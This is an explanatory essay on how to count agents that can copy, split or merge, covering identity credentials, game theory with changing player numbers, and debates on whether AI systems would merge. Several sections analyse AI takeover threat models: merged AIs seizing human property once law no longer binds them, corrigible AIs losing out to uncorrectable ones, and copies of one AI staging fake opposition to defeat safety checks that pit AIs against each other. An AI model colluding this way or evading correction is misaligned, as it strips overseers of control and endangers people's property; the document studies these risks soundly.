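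### Proving who is behind an account

Organisers can also check identities. In 2024, Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues proposed personhood credentials, which would let people prove online that they are human without revealing who they are. An issuer, such as a government, would give each person at most one. A website could then limit each person to one account without being able to link it to their accounts elsewhere.

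Such a credential would stop Yusuf from registering twice, but not from paying a friend to register for him. People could also sell or lend their credentials. The issuers would have considerable power over who can take part. And a credential shows only that an account belongs to a person, who may have handed every decision to an AI.

Other proposals would identify the AI systems themselves. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues suggested giving each running instance of a system an identifier linked to information about the system. Tobin South and colleagues proposed in 2025 that AI agents carry credentials showing which person authorised them and what they may do. An auctioneer could then see that ten bidding programs work for the same company and treat them as one bidder.

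These identifiers make it possible to count owners instead of programs. This is enough as long as every program acts for an owner, but it leaves open how to count programs that have interests of their own.

### When the copies are real

Unlike a false name, a copy may be a second agent with a claim of its own. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom write that if some programs have morally important interests, their numbers could grow far faster than any human population, because copying software takes very little time. Treating each mind equally could then give most votes and resources to whoever copied themselves most. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2022), they discuss how norms designed for humans might have to change for minds that can be copied.

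Checking identities wouldn't solve this problem, because every copy could truthfully say that it is a separate mind. One solution is to divide the original's vote among its copies. Splitting a vote, like splitting a creditor's claim, then leaves the total unchanged, so nobody gains political weight by copying themselves. But human parents don't have to share their votes with their adult children, while a thousand copies that have lived separate lives for 30 years would still have only one vote between them, even though they may disagree about almost everything.

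A waiting period before new copies can vote would at least stop agents from gaining votes by copying themselves just before an election. It would work less well against patient agents, who could start copying decades in advance. Limits on copying would let every mind keep a full vote, but they would restrict reproduction. If a society gives every mind a full vote and doesn't limit copying, the fastest copiers may eventually outvote everyone else.

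## Does game theory still work when the number of players changes during play?

Agents can also split, merge or create others during a game, so the next decision involves a different set of players. Researchers disagree about whether game theory can handle this. Abramsky, Banzhaf and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* that, to their knowledge, the mathematics for understanding systems that add or remove selves in real time "does not yet exist". But Sharma and colleagues have proved that equilibria exist in games whose players can create other players.

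Abramsky and colleagues' main example is *Physarum polycephalum*, a slime mould made of one mass of cytoplasm with many nuclei. As it stretches towards food, an experimenter can cut off the leading few millimetres, which leaves two individuals. The small piece can eat the food alone or rejoin the rest first. In Nautilus' *The Biologist Blowing Our Minds*, Michael Levin, a co-author of the paper, compares this to a prisoner's dilemma in which players can also split and merge.

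Suppose the small piece weighs 1 milligram, the rest weighs 99 and the food weighs 10. If the piece eats alone, it gets 10 milligrams of food per milligram of body. If it rejoins the rest and the food spreads evenly, each milligram of body gets 0.1 milligrams. But the piece would no longer exist as a separate individual, so it isn't obvious that 0.1 is its payoff.

Embryos raise a similar problem. An early embryo is a sheet of cells, and if a researcher scratches it into separate islands, each island can develop into its own embryo, producing conjoined twins or triplets. According to Abramsky and colleagues, genes don't fix how many individuals a sheet forms, and the number can range from zero to about half a dozen.

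### Listing every possible player in advance

Sharma and colleagues' proof turns a game with a growing population into an ordinary game with a fixed list of players. They set a maximum population and list every player who could ever exist. Players who haven't been born yet have only one available action, "do nothing", and receive a reward of 0. Creating a player then just means moving to a state of the game in which someone on the list has more options. With a maximum of three players, the list looks like this:

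| Players alive | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Acts or creates | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| Two | Acts or creates | Acts or creates | Does nothing |
| Three | Acts | Acts | Acts |

This game has finitely many players, states and actions, and players discount future rewards. A. M. Fink proved in 1964 that such games have an equilibrium, even if the available actions depend on the state. In this equilibrium, players may have to choose at random, but their strategies depend only on the current state. An unborn player can't deviate because it has only one action, so removing the unborn players from the description leaves an equilibrium of the original game.

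Sharma and colleagues also prove a stronger result for games that end after a limited number of rounds, if everyone sees and remembers all past actions. These games have an equilibrium that doesn't rely on threats a player would have no reason to carry out.

The first proof has a weakness unrelated to population size. It relies on Fink's theorem, which assumes that players can see the full state of the game, so the proof doesn't directly cover players who see only part of the state. Sharma and colleagues' framework includes such players.

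Their model also leaves out death, merging, changes of goal and unlimited populations. Some of these gaps look easy to fill. A player who dies could go back to having "do nothing" as their only action, since the proof doesn't require the population to keep growing. Merged players could go on the list of players too. For Priya, Quinn and Rosa, the list would have seven names: the three individuals, three merged pairs and one merged trio. For ten people, it would have 1,023. An agent that changes its goal could count as a new player, provided it could adopt only finitely many goals.

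Game theory has more difficulty when the number of players is unlimited. If two owners in Cournot's market can create competing divisions for free, at least one of them always wants to create more. Under any limit, both create as many as they are allowed, so raising the limit from ten divisions each to 100 cuts each owner's profit from about $3.30 to about 36 cents. A limit guarantees an equilibrium, but in this market the equilibrium depends entirely on the limit chosen.

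Abramsky and colleagues' claim is therefore too broad if it covers games where players can only multiply, up to a fixed maximum. But they asked for mathematics that explains how such systems behave, and proving that an equilibrium exists explains little of that. A game can have many equilibria, and Sharma and colleagues do not establish when learning agents will reach one.

### Programs that create teammates

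Sharma and colleagues also ran experiments with programs that learn by trial and error. In one, predators hunt 42 prey on a 21-by-21 grid. Two predators must be next to a prey to catch it. Each run starts with two predators, and any predator can create another, up to a maximum of ten.

In the first version, the predators share 5 points equally for each catch, and creating a predator deducts 10 points. Predators that learned to maximise their own reward avoided creating others. Those trained to maximise the team's total reward, using a method called VDN, converged on creating about six.

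The two goals lead to different decisions because a new predator takes a share of every catch. Suppose two predators would catch 20 prey and earn 50 points each, and adding a third predator costs 10 points. The third predator raises the team's total if the catch rises above 22, since two extra prey cover the cost. But it benefits the original two only if the catch rises above 33, because each of them gets a third of the catch instead of half and they split the cost of adding the new predator.

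In the second version, every predator receives the full 5 points for each catch, and creating a predator carries a penalty of 50 points. Even if the team would catch all 42 prey without it, an extra predator that is present throughout adds 210 points to the total. With VDN, the population grew to its maximum of ten. As with Alice's copies, adding up everyone's rewards gives the group a reason to create more members. Sharma and colleagues calculate that ten predators would also have been best for each individual, but the individual learners did not discover this.

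Another test varied the food supply, with 20, 40, 60 or 80 prey on a larger grid. Small fixed teams did well when prey were scarce, and large ones when prey were plentiful. A team that could choose its own size created more predators when prey were plentiful, and it performed about as well as the best fixed team at each prey level.

In a foraging task, agents also had to choose what kind of teammate to create. The team started with one level-1 agent and one level-2 agent, and the food items had levels 2, 3, 4 and 5. To collect an item, agents whose levels added up to at least the item's level had to stand around it. New agents inherited their creator's level. Adding a second level-2 agent brought the team's total to 5, enough to collect the largest item, while adding a second level-1 agent would have brought it only to 4. Three of the four learning methods found this solution, and the fourth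 came close.

One of those three methods, PPO, trains each agent to maximise its own reward, so individual learners don't always avoid creating others. Here the level-2 agent benefits from having a helper because it earns 2 points from each of the two largest items and contributes only half a point towards creating the new agent.

The third task has a wall with a gate that is sometimes closed. An agent can walk through the open gate alone. If the gate is closed, it has to cross a series of puddles, and it can move from one puddle to the next only by standing on another agent. Agents can create new agents, but unlike in the other tasks, a new agent doesn't share its creator's decision rule. The agents learned to create a partner when the gate was closed and to go alone when it was open.

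In all three tasks, the designers decided how new agents would be rewarded. The experiments therefore don't test whether an agent would create others that might work against it.

### Merging as a move

*Game-based coalescence over multi-agent systems* (2019) studies a game in which players can choose to merge. Two players start in different positions, which could stand for two parties' policies. Each decides whether to move towards the other. If only one moves, they merge at the position of the player who stayed. If both move, they meet halfway, and if neither does, they stay separate.

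Suppose each player gains 6 if they merge, and a player loses 4 by moving the whole way or 2 by moving halfway. The first number in each cell is Row's payoff.

| | Column moves | Column stays |
|---|---|---|
| Row moves | 4, 4 | 2, 6 |
| Row stays | 6, 2 | 0, 0 |

Each player wants to merge but would rather the other moved. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each moves half the time, so they merge three quarters of the time. If moving reduces a player's payoff by twice as much, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Neither player moves and both get 0, although each would still get 2 if they met halfway.

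After a merger in this model, the members make decisions together and receive identical payoffs. *Split-Merge Dynamics for Shapley-Fair Coalition Formation* (2026) instead keeps every player separate. Its procedure repeatedly splits groups that fail a fairness test based on the Shapley value, then merges groups that would gain by joining. It can stop only when every group passes the test and no profitable merger remains. Because only the grouping changes, it is always clear whose payoff matters.

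In a 2025 paper, Lakshwin Shreesha, Federico Pigozzi, Adam Goldstein and Levin used a repeated, spatial prisoner's dilemma to study how organisms come to have many cells. Agents in this version can merge and split, so their number varies. Levin Lab's *Tools and Software* lists the accompanying program.

In any game of this kind, the modeller has to decide what a merged player earns, and that decision can determine whether merging is worthwhile. Suppose Priya, Quinn and Rosa play the prisoner's dilemma in pairs, with the usual payoffs, and everyone defects. Quinn and Rosa each get 1 from each of their two games, so together they get 4. Now suppose they merge, and the merged player and Priya defect against each other.

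| Rule for the merged player | Its payoff |
|---|---|
| It plays Priya once | 1 |
| It plays Priya once for each of its two parts | 2 |
| The same, and its parts also earn 3 each by cooperating with each other | 8 |

Quinn and Rosa would do better to stay separate under the first two rules, but they double their total by merging under the third. A simulation could therefore show mergers spreading or dying out depending on how the modeller counts payoffs.

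### Choosing how many people play

The number of players in a game can also change while the population stays the same size. In Hansen and Chalub's *Population dynamics and games of variable size* (2024), a randomly chosen individual decides how many others will join a game, and those others are drawn at random from the population. More successful types then become more common.

The preferred group size can matter as much as the payoffs. Suppose a pair produces a benefit only if its members are different types, and a group of three only if its members are all the same type. If everyone chooses pairs, the rarer type does better and both types survive, but if everyone chooses groups of three, the more common type does better and eventually takes over. Hansen and Chalub show that a population can switch between these two patterns without any change in the payoffs.

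They use the model to explain how animals might evolve to work for others who aren't their relatives. A task requires several cooperative individuals, but only the one who called the group together benefits. Cooperative individuals gather large groups and bear a cost when they lead a successful one. Uncooperative individuals never help. If they can gather only groups too small for the task, the cooperative type almost certainly takes over once it is common enough. If they can gather equally large groups, the uncooperative type takes over instead, because it gets the same benefit without the cost.

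Hansen and Chalub note that the usual proof that an equilibrium exists still works in their model. Choosing a group size is just another strategy, and it doesn't create or remove players.

Other models let the population change, but not through the players' decisions. *Information Theory*, a 2004 paper that applies statistical physics to games, treats players like gas particles whose number can vary. In Ispolatov, Simon and Doebeli's *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models* (2026), individuals are born and die, whole groups split or go extinct, and payoffs affect how often these events happen.

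### Whose gain counts?

Checking for an equilibrium means comparing the same player's payoff with and without a deviation. After a split, more than one agent may have a claim to be that player.

Suppose a cell can stay whole and get 10 units of food, or divide into two cells that get 7 each. Dividing is better if the original cell's payoff is the new cells' total of 14. It is worse if the payoff is their average, or what one of them gets, since both are 7. The definition of equilibrium doesn't determine which figure to use.

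Evolutionary biologists can handle a changing number of players by counting offspring. Gao, Traulsen and Pichugin (2019) look for the way of splitting that makes a population of cell clusters grow fastest in *Interacting cells driving the evolution of multicellular life cycles*. For the vast majority of two-player games between cells, the best method is either to release single cells or to break into two roughly equal clusters. Growth is a sensible measure of what natural selection favours, but it may not suit a company that spins off a division, since the company may not be trying to maximise its number of successors.

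The problem is easier if an agent's goal doesn't refer to itself. An agent that wants a forest to survive can compare futures in which it merges, splits or disappears, just as people who write wills have preferences about what happens after they die. The slime mould case is harder because the small piece's goal might be to get food for itself, and someone then has to decide whether the rejoined mass counts as "itself".

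If players can die, the modeller also has to decide what not existing is worth. Adding the same number to all of a player's payoffs normally doesn't change its best choice. But if being dead is worth 0, an agent that loses 0.01 points for every step it stays alive does better by dying, and adding 1 to its reward for each step alive reverses that. Sharma and colleagues also assign 0 to players who don't exist, but nobody in their model can die, so this can't affect a player's choices about its own survival.

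Whether a merger lasts can depend on who can undo it. Suppose Quinn and Rosa have merged, and their two parts cooperate and earn 3 each. If Rosa's part could split off and defect before Quinn's part responded, it would earn 5 and leave Quinn's part with 0. Rosa's part would gain 2, but the pair's total would fall from 6 to 5. The merged player therefore stays together if it controls the decision to split and wants the highest total. If either part can decide alone, the merger isn't an equilibrium.

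A modeller who lists every possible player in advance still has to say who controls the split and what that controller wants. In living tissue, that control can change. Abramsky and colleagues describe cancer as a case where a cell loses its electrical connection to its neighbours. While connected, the cell can't easily act on its own. Once the connection breaks, it can treat the rest of the body as its environment, and moving elsewhere becomes an option.

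## Could AI systems merge, and would they be under pressure to?

*Prefer Law To Values*, by the economist Robin Hanson (2009), argues that people should worry less about what future robots want than about whether robots and humans live under the same law. Someone who had to move abroad would look for a country with well-paid work, good things to buy and safety from theft and violence, rather than compare people's answers to surveys about values. Once robots can do everything far better than people, humans will be more like retirees choosing a country. With few skills to sell, they will mainly need the robots to respect their property. Hanson thought humans could then live comfortably for a long time if robots "use the same law to keep the peace among themselves" as they use with humans.

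That condition matters because a powerful AI might otherwise gain by taking what people own. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a post partly in favour of Hanson's view, gives a rough test. At first glance, an AI would take a human's property if the property's value to the AI, minus the cost of taking it, exceeded the value of anything the human might produce with it. Suppose some land is worth $100 to an AI, its human owner could produce $20 with it, and seizing it costs $30. The AI would gain $70 by seizing the land, far more than it could get by trading with the owner. But if the seizure also weakened the law that protects the AI's own property from other AIs, at a cost of $60, the AI would gain only $10 and would do better to trade.

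In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argued that merging would remove this protection, because AIs that can combine their utility functions don't need laws to keep the peace among themselves. In the example, a merged AI has no rivals to fear, so the $60 cost disappears and seizing the land becomes profitable again. Dai concluded that trying to make human laws last into an age of powerful AI would probably be futile. The argument is strongest if nearly all powerful AIs join the same merger, since several rival blocs would still need some way to settle disputes.

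Even without a merger, shared law can fail to protect the weak, because a law that keeps the peace among the strong may not cover anyone else. One commenter pointed out that European states divided up much of Africa and Asia even though they constantly fought each other. A Native American leader who expected treaties and the European balance of power to protect his people would have been badly wrong.

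### Can an AI merge if humans can correct it?

Dai's other argument is that corrigible AIs, which let humans shut them down or change how they work, might lose out to AIs that can merge freely. Suppose a corrigible AI and one that has no overseers consider building a joint successor. If the successor accepts human correction, the first AI's overseers could override the goals it took from the second AI. If it doesn't, the first AI has helped build something its overseers can't control. Two corrigible AIs with different overseers have a similar problem. Dai concluded that any safety method meant to keep AIs competitive must also preserve their ability to coordinate.

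There may be ways to reduce this disadvantage. The overseers could join the negotiations and accept a successor that they can correct only jointly, or only in certain ways. Companies face a milder version of the problem, because shareholders can replace the managers who signed a contract. Other firms still deal with them because courts enforce the contract against the company. Corrigible AIs could also rely on courts, but only while courts have power over both sides.

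### Would merging be easy?

Dai thinks enforcement is usually a bigger obstacle to cooperation than bargaining. A commenter had suggested that wars happen only when the two sides don't both know who would win, since otherwise they would agree to avoid the cost of fighting. Dai replied with an example in which countries A and B both know that A would have a 90% chance of winning a war, and that fighting would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could roll a ten-sided die instead, with A taking over B on nine of the numbers. But if nobody can enforce the result, A will attack anyway when it loses the roll. B's chance of being conquered then rises from 90% to 99%, so B has no reason to agree to the roll.

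Merging would remove that temptation, but it may not remove every obstacle to coordination. Hanson has said that agents with perfectly matched values can still coordinate badly. Dai found this puzzling, because most real-world coordination costs seem to come from differences in values. The two bakery salespeople support Hanson's claim, since they share a goal but still lose money because they can't compare orders. But a phone call would solve their problem, which suggests that Dai is right about agents that can communicate easily.

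Critics also doubt that advanced AIs will have explicit utility functions to combine. An AI's goals may be spread through a neural network in a form that nobody can write down. Dai answered that AIs could combine their goals without writing them down, by isolating the parts of each network that encode them and training a new system to maximise a weighted average of those parts' outputs. The AIs would probably still need to understand something about those parts to agree on the weights. Dai added that any AIs whose goals were easier to isolate could merge and outcompete the rest.

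Another objection is that software may be able to break promises and escape punishment more easily than people can. A person has one body, which makes it hard to hide from a government, while a program might copy itself to computers all over the world. AIs could also differ from one another more than people do, and so find each other harder to predict. Dai replied that AI designers, or competition between AIs, will eventually explore many more kinds of mind than biological evolution has. Some of these minds should be much better at coordinating than humans, which would give them a competitive advantage. This is a reason to expect that a solution exists, but it doesn't explain how to rule out a hidden copy, and secure joint construction also has to assume that there isn't one.

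Other critics accept that AIs will coordinate better than humans but expect this ability to grow gradually. If so, power would become concentrated over time, and people could notice the danger and respond. Humans might also hand over control when AIs were only modestly better at coordinating. At that stage, even powerful AIs could still be better off obeying laws than fighting. A supporter of Dai's view replied that gradual progress can still end with AIs acting as a single agent. Both claims can be true, because gradual change would make the early years safer but would protect people later only if they used those years to prepare.

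### Pressure to have simpler goals

In a 2025 exchange with Ngo, Dai worried that the prospect of mergers would push agents to become expected utility maximisers before they understood what their utility functions should be. If expected utility maximisers can merge easily, other agents have a reason to become expected utility maximisers too, either to join the winning coalition or to defend themselves against it. These agents could include humans, and AIs that share human values.

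Suppose an independent agent controls 100 units of resources, and a member of a coalition controls the equivalent of 150. To join, an agent must adopt a simplified goal that captures only part of what it cares about.

| | Simplified goal captures 80% | Simplified goal captures 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Stays independent | 100 | 100 |
| Joins the coalition | 120 | 90 |
| Stays independent after the coalition has grown strong | 50 | 50 |

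The first agent joins willingly and the second stays out. But if the coalition becomes strong enough to cut outsiders to 50 units, the second agent joins too and ends up with 90, less than it would have had if the coalition had never formed.

Ngo at first doubted that this would matter much, expecting AIs with explicit utility functions to be too weak to compete, just as older programs built from hand-written rules couldn't compete with neural networks. But Ngo then noticed that companies come close to having an explicit utility function, because they try to maximise shareholder value. This helps them raise money and merge. Royal marriages worked similarly. Castile and Aragon, for example, could unite because both sides treated each country's complicated interests as if they were the simpler interests of its ruler.

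Ngo also imagined a small council that decides how the world uses artificial general intelligence. A dictatorship could easily join if the council offered its dictator a seat, but a democracy would find it harder because its citizens might not want their current leader to have so much power.

From these examples, Ngo concluded that merging depends more on having goals that others can easily understand ("legible" goals) than on maximising expected utility. An agent can do either without the other. A neural network might maximise expected utility even if nobody can tell what its utility function is. An agent that judges every gamble by its worst possible result doesn't maximise expected utility, but a partner can easily understand what it wants. Ngo's view fits the problem of trust better than Dai's original wording does, because agents building a joint successor have to check that it will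 serve them both.

Owners might also change their AIs' goals for strategic reasons. Hadfield and Koh describe a game in which people first choose the preferences of their AI agents, and the agents then bargain for them. Each person has a reason to choose a tough agent that isn't too eager for a deal. If everyone does so, the agents may miss deals that would have benefited both sides. This competition pushes the agents' goals away from what people want, but doesn't necessarily make those goals simpler.

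Ngo gave Dai three reasons for optimism. The universe is so large that bargaining could leave everyone much better off. Few existing agents want their goals to become much simpler, so they have a strong incentive to agree not to compete in ways that would simplify them. And powerful agents might spend some of their resources on the values of their weaker predecessors, so that each generation has less reason to fight the next. Ngo calls this last idea the generational contract.

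The size of the universe is the weakest of these reasons. An agent that values every extra galaxy as much as the one before would always rather take more than share. An agreement not to simplify is more promising, but it would need enforcement, because each agent could gain by being the first to break it. Another participant in the exchange agreed with Ngo that people may not need simpler goals to compete, and suggested a further reason. An AI could pursue a simple goal, such as keeping humans alive and later giving them back their resources. Partners could check this goal fairly easily, and people wouldn't have to work out everything they value first.

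### Do language models have stable preferences?

Today's leading AI systems are mostly built around language models. To merge two of them by weighted sum, someone would have to know what each prefers.

In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a set of 500. They found that a utility function fitted the answers well, and better for larger models. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether such preferences extend sensibly to new cases. For example, a model that prefers a treatment for a mild illness to a new museum should normally also prefer a treatment for a deadly illness to the museum.

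Ajayi and colleagues wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes and ordered each set of seven from least to most desirable. They had models choose between every version and each of 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times per pair. A model passed for a given outcome and alternative if it chose each version at least as often as any worse one. The table shows how often three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed.

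| Model | Without reasoning first | With reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped all three models, but the largest was less consistent than the mid-sized one. A model fails the test if it shows even one small dip across the seven versions, yet it passes if it chooses the same side every time, so the results don't show that the models lack preferences. They do cast doubt on the idea that larger models automatically have more coherent preferences.

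Preferences also depend on what a model is doing. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models make over 1.2 million choices, either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. In one experiment with 50 outcomes, the models' broad priorities stayed the same, but the rates at which they traded one outcome against another typically changed by a factor of about 2.5. With a change of that size, a model that counted one life in one region as equal to two in another would instead count it as equal to five.

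In another experiment, which asked the models to compare 15 countries, greater capability again didn't bring greater stability. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context. Its rankings differed significantly between contexts in 33 of 60 comparisons, versus 15 of 60 for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

This is a problem for a merger because a weighted sum has to get the exchange rates between outcomes right. A model that negotiated a merger in the style of a formal contract might agree to terms it would reject in a casual conversation.

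On some subjects, models are more consistent. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that eight models gave the same answer at least 95.9% of the time when asked to choose between films, with randomness set to zero. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang and Diggans, 2026) found that nine models were each consistent about flights, restaurants and products but disagreed widely with one another, so they would have something to bargain over. But *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports large inconsistencies when questions about items and prices took different forms, even in a model as advanced as Claude Opus 4.8.

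### Averaging two neural networks

Engineers can already combine some pairs of neural networks without writing down either network's objective. A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. (Engineers also call these weights, but they are unrelated to the weights in a merged utility function.) If two networks have the same structure, an engineer can average each parameter of one with the matching parameter of the other.

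In 2023, Alexandre Ramé and colleagues used this method to combine goals, and called the results "rewarded soups". They made copies of one trained network, trained each copy further on a different reward, and then averaged the copies' parameters. In tasks involving text, images and simulated movement, the averaged networks did about as well as networks trained directly on a weighted sum of the rewards. The researchers could choose different compromises between the rewards by changing the proportions in the average, without more training.

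A small example shows why this can work and why it can fall short. Suppose a network has only two parameters, *x* and *y*. The first goal is best served when both are 0, and the second when both are 1. The first goal is four times as sensitive to errors in *y* as to errors in *x*, and the second is the reverse:

Score on goal 1 = −*x*² − 4*y*²

Score on goal 2 = −4(*x* − 1)² − (*y* − 1)²

| Network | *x*, *y* | Score on goal 1 | Score on goal 2 |
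|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on goal 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | −5 |
| Trained on goal 2 | 1, 1 | −5 | 0 |
| Average of the two | 0.5, 0.5 | −1.25 | −1.25 |
| Trained on the sum of both goals | 0.8, 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

Averaging scores much better on both goals than tossing a coin between the two original networks, which has an expected score of −2.5 on each goal. But the average doesn't reach the Pareto frontier. Training on both goals does better because it sets each parameter to suit the goal for which that parameter matters more. If both goals had been equally sensitive to each parameter, the average would have been the best possible compromise.

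The method also works only if the networks are closely related. Two networks trained separately from scratch may store the same skill in different places, so averaging them can destroy it. Networks with different numbers of parameters have no matching set to average. Rival companies' AIs would therefore usually have to train a new network together, which brings back the trust problems that joint construction is meant to solve. Whichever method they use, they still have to agree on how much weight each AI gets.

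### What exactly would merge?

It isn't obvious which part of an AI system is the agent. Kulveit (2025), in *The Pando Problem*, compares this to a problem in biology. Pando is a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens in Utah that grow from one root system. Each trunk seems to be an individual, since chopping it down leaves the others standing, but by some estimates the whole grove is the largest organism on Earth.

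Kulveit lists several things that people might mean by an individual AI. It could be a single conversation, a trained network, or a family of networks that keeps the same name through many updates. It could also be a character, such as the helpful assistant that a network has learned to play, or even all similar AIs together. A merger would mean something different in each case:

| What counts as the agent | What merging might involve | Main difficulty |
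|---|---|---|
| A conversation | Continuing from the combined records of two conversations | Conversations can be short-lived, and copying one creates another agent |
| A character | Training a network to play a compromise between two characters | The network may still be able to play the originals |
| A trained network | Averaging parameters or training a new network | Separately trained networks rarely match |
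| A family of networks | Developing one successor to two product lines | The companies decide, and later updates can change the goals |
| All similar AIs | Nothing, if they already act alike | Nobody can negotiate for the whole group |

Characters make joint construction especially difficult because it requires the original agents to shut down. One network can support several characters, and Kulveit thinks developers could probably recreate a character fairly well by training a different network on enough of its past conversations. Someone who wanted a way out of a merger might therefore need only a saved set of conversations, which would be much easier to hide than a working copy of a large network.

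Uncertainty about what counts as an individual also affects some safety proposals that set AIs against each other as a check, because they assume the AIs are separate players. Kulveit suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and making the hands fight. A real fight is difficult because each hand's controller knows too much about what the other hand is about to do, but a staged fight is easy. Two copies of one AI might similarly look like opponents while acting together.

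AIs could act together without merging or even communicating. Kulveit argues that AIs with similar training could coordinate because each expects the others to behave as it does. There is related evidence from simpler programs in markets. Hadfield and Koh report that independent pricing programs have learned to keep prices above the competitive level in repeated games. They also report real-world evidence from German petrol stations, which began to use algorithmic pricing in 2017.

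Researchers haven't agreed on whether to treat the conversation, the character or the network as the AI that would merge. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) cites a finding by Douglas and colleagues that telling an AI to think of its identity differently can influence its behaviour and what it reports about itself. An AI might therefore want different terms for a merger depending on which of the three it identified with. The same paper argues that two systems can have the same "functional self" and still be separate candidates for moral concern. Merging two identical systems might therefore reduce the number of beings whose welfare counts, even though it would need no compromise between their goals.

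### Counting AIs in law

Courts may have to decide how to count AI agents before philosophers agree on a method. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a home assistant that makes 17 copies of itself to speed up a slow internet connection. The copies consult other companies' AIs, and one of these systems breaks into a defence contractor's network. Some of the programs no longer exist by the time the FBI arrives. The original assistant and its copies could count as one agent or as 18.

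Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" from "thick" identification. Thin identification connects each action by an AI to a responsible human, much as banks have to know who their customers are. The agent identifiers that could expose a bidder's extra accounts would help with this. Thick identification sorts the AIs themselves into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can punish the right one. They think the law needs both. If a shop assistant commits a murder, punishing only the employer wouldn't do much to deter other murderers, because employers can't watch everything their staff do, and owners often won't be able to watch everything their AIs do either.

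The proposed solution is a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, sign contracts and go to court. An action would count as the A-corp's own only if it carried a secure digital certificate. An AI manager would control the certificate and could give other AIs limited permission to use it.

Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to work out for themselves where one AI ends and another begins, so their proposal doesn't require a court to decide. AIs need money and computing power for almost any goal, and an A-corp's managers would lose these if they gave control to AIs with different goals. They would therefore share control only with AIs that had the same goals. A-corps that chose badly would run out of resources and disappear.

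The survivors would then respond to penalties even if none of their AIs cared about the law. Suppose an illegal shortcut would earn an A-corp $1 million but carries a 50% chance of a $3 million penalty. The shortcut loses $500,000 on average, so managers who want to keep the A-corp's resources will avoid it. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued instead for banning businesses run by algorithms, because they would mostly be useful for crime. Arbel and colleagues reply that A-corps would help to prevent crime. But they don't expect enough people to adopt A-corps voluntarily, and they discuss making them compulsory.

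The plan relies on managers knowing which AIs share their goals. Trhlik and colleagues' results suggest that this will be hard, since an AI that passes an audit in one context may choose differently in another. Competition could still remove badly run A-corps, but only after they had done some damage. Competition would also favour AIs whose goals are easy to check, which would add to the pressure that worries Dai.

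A-corps would give AIs a reason to value courts and property, as Hanson hoped, as long as humans could enforce judgments against them. A-corps would also make some mergers visible, because two that combined would have to bring their assets under one certificate. But the AIs running two A-corps could adopt a common goal and keep both certificates, and might then act as one agent even though they were legally two.
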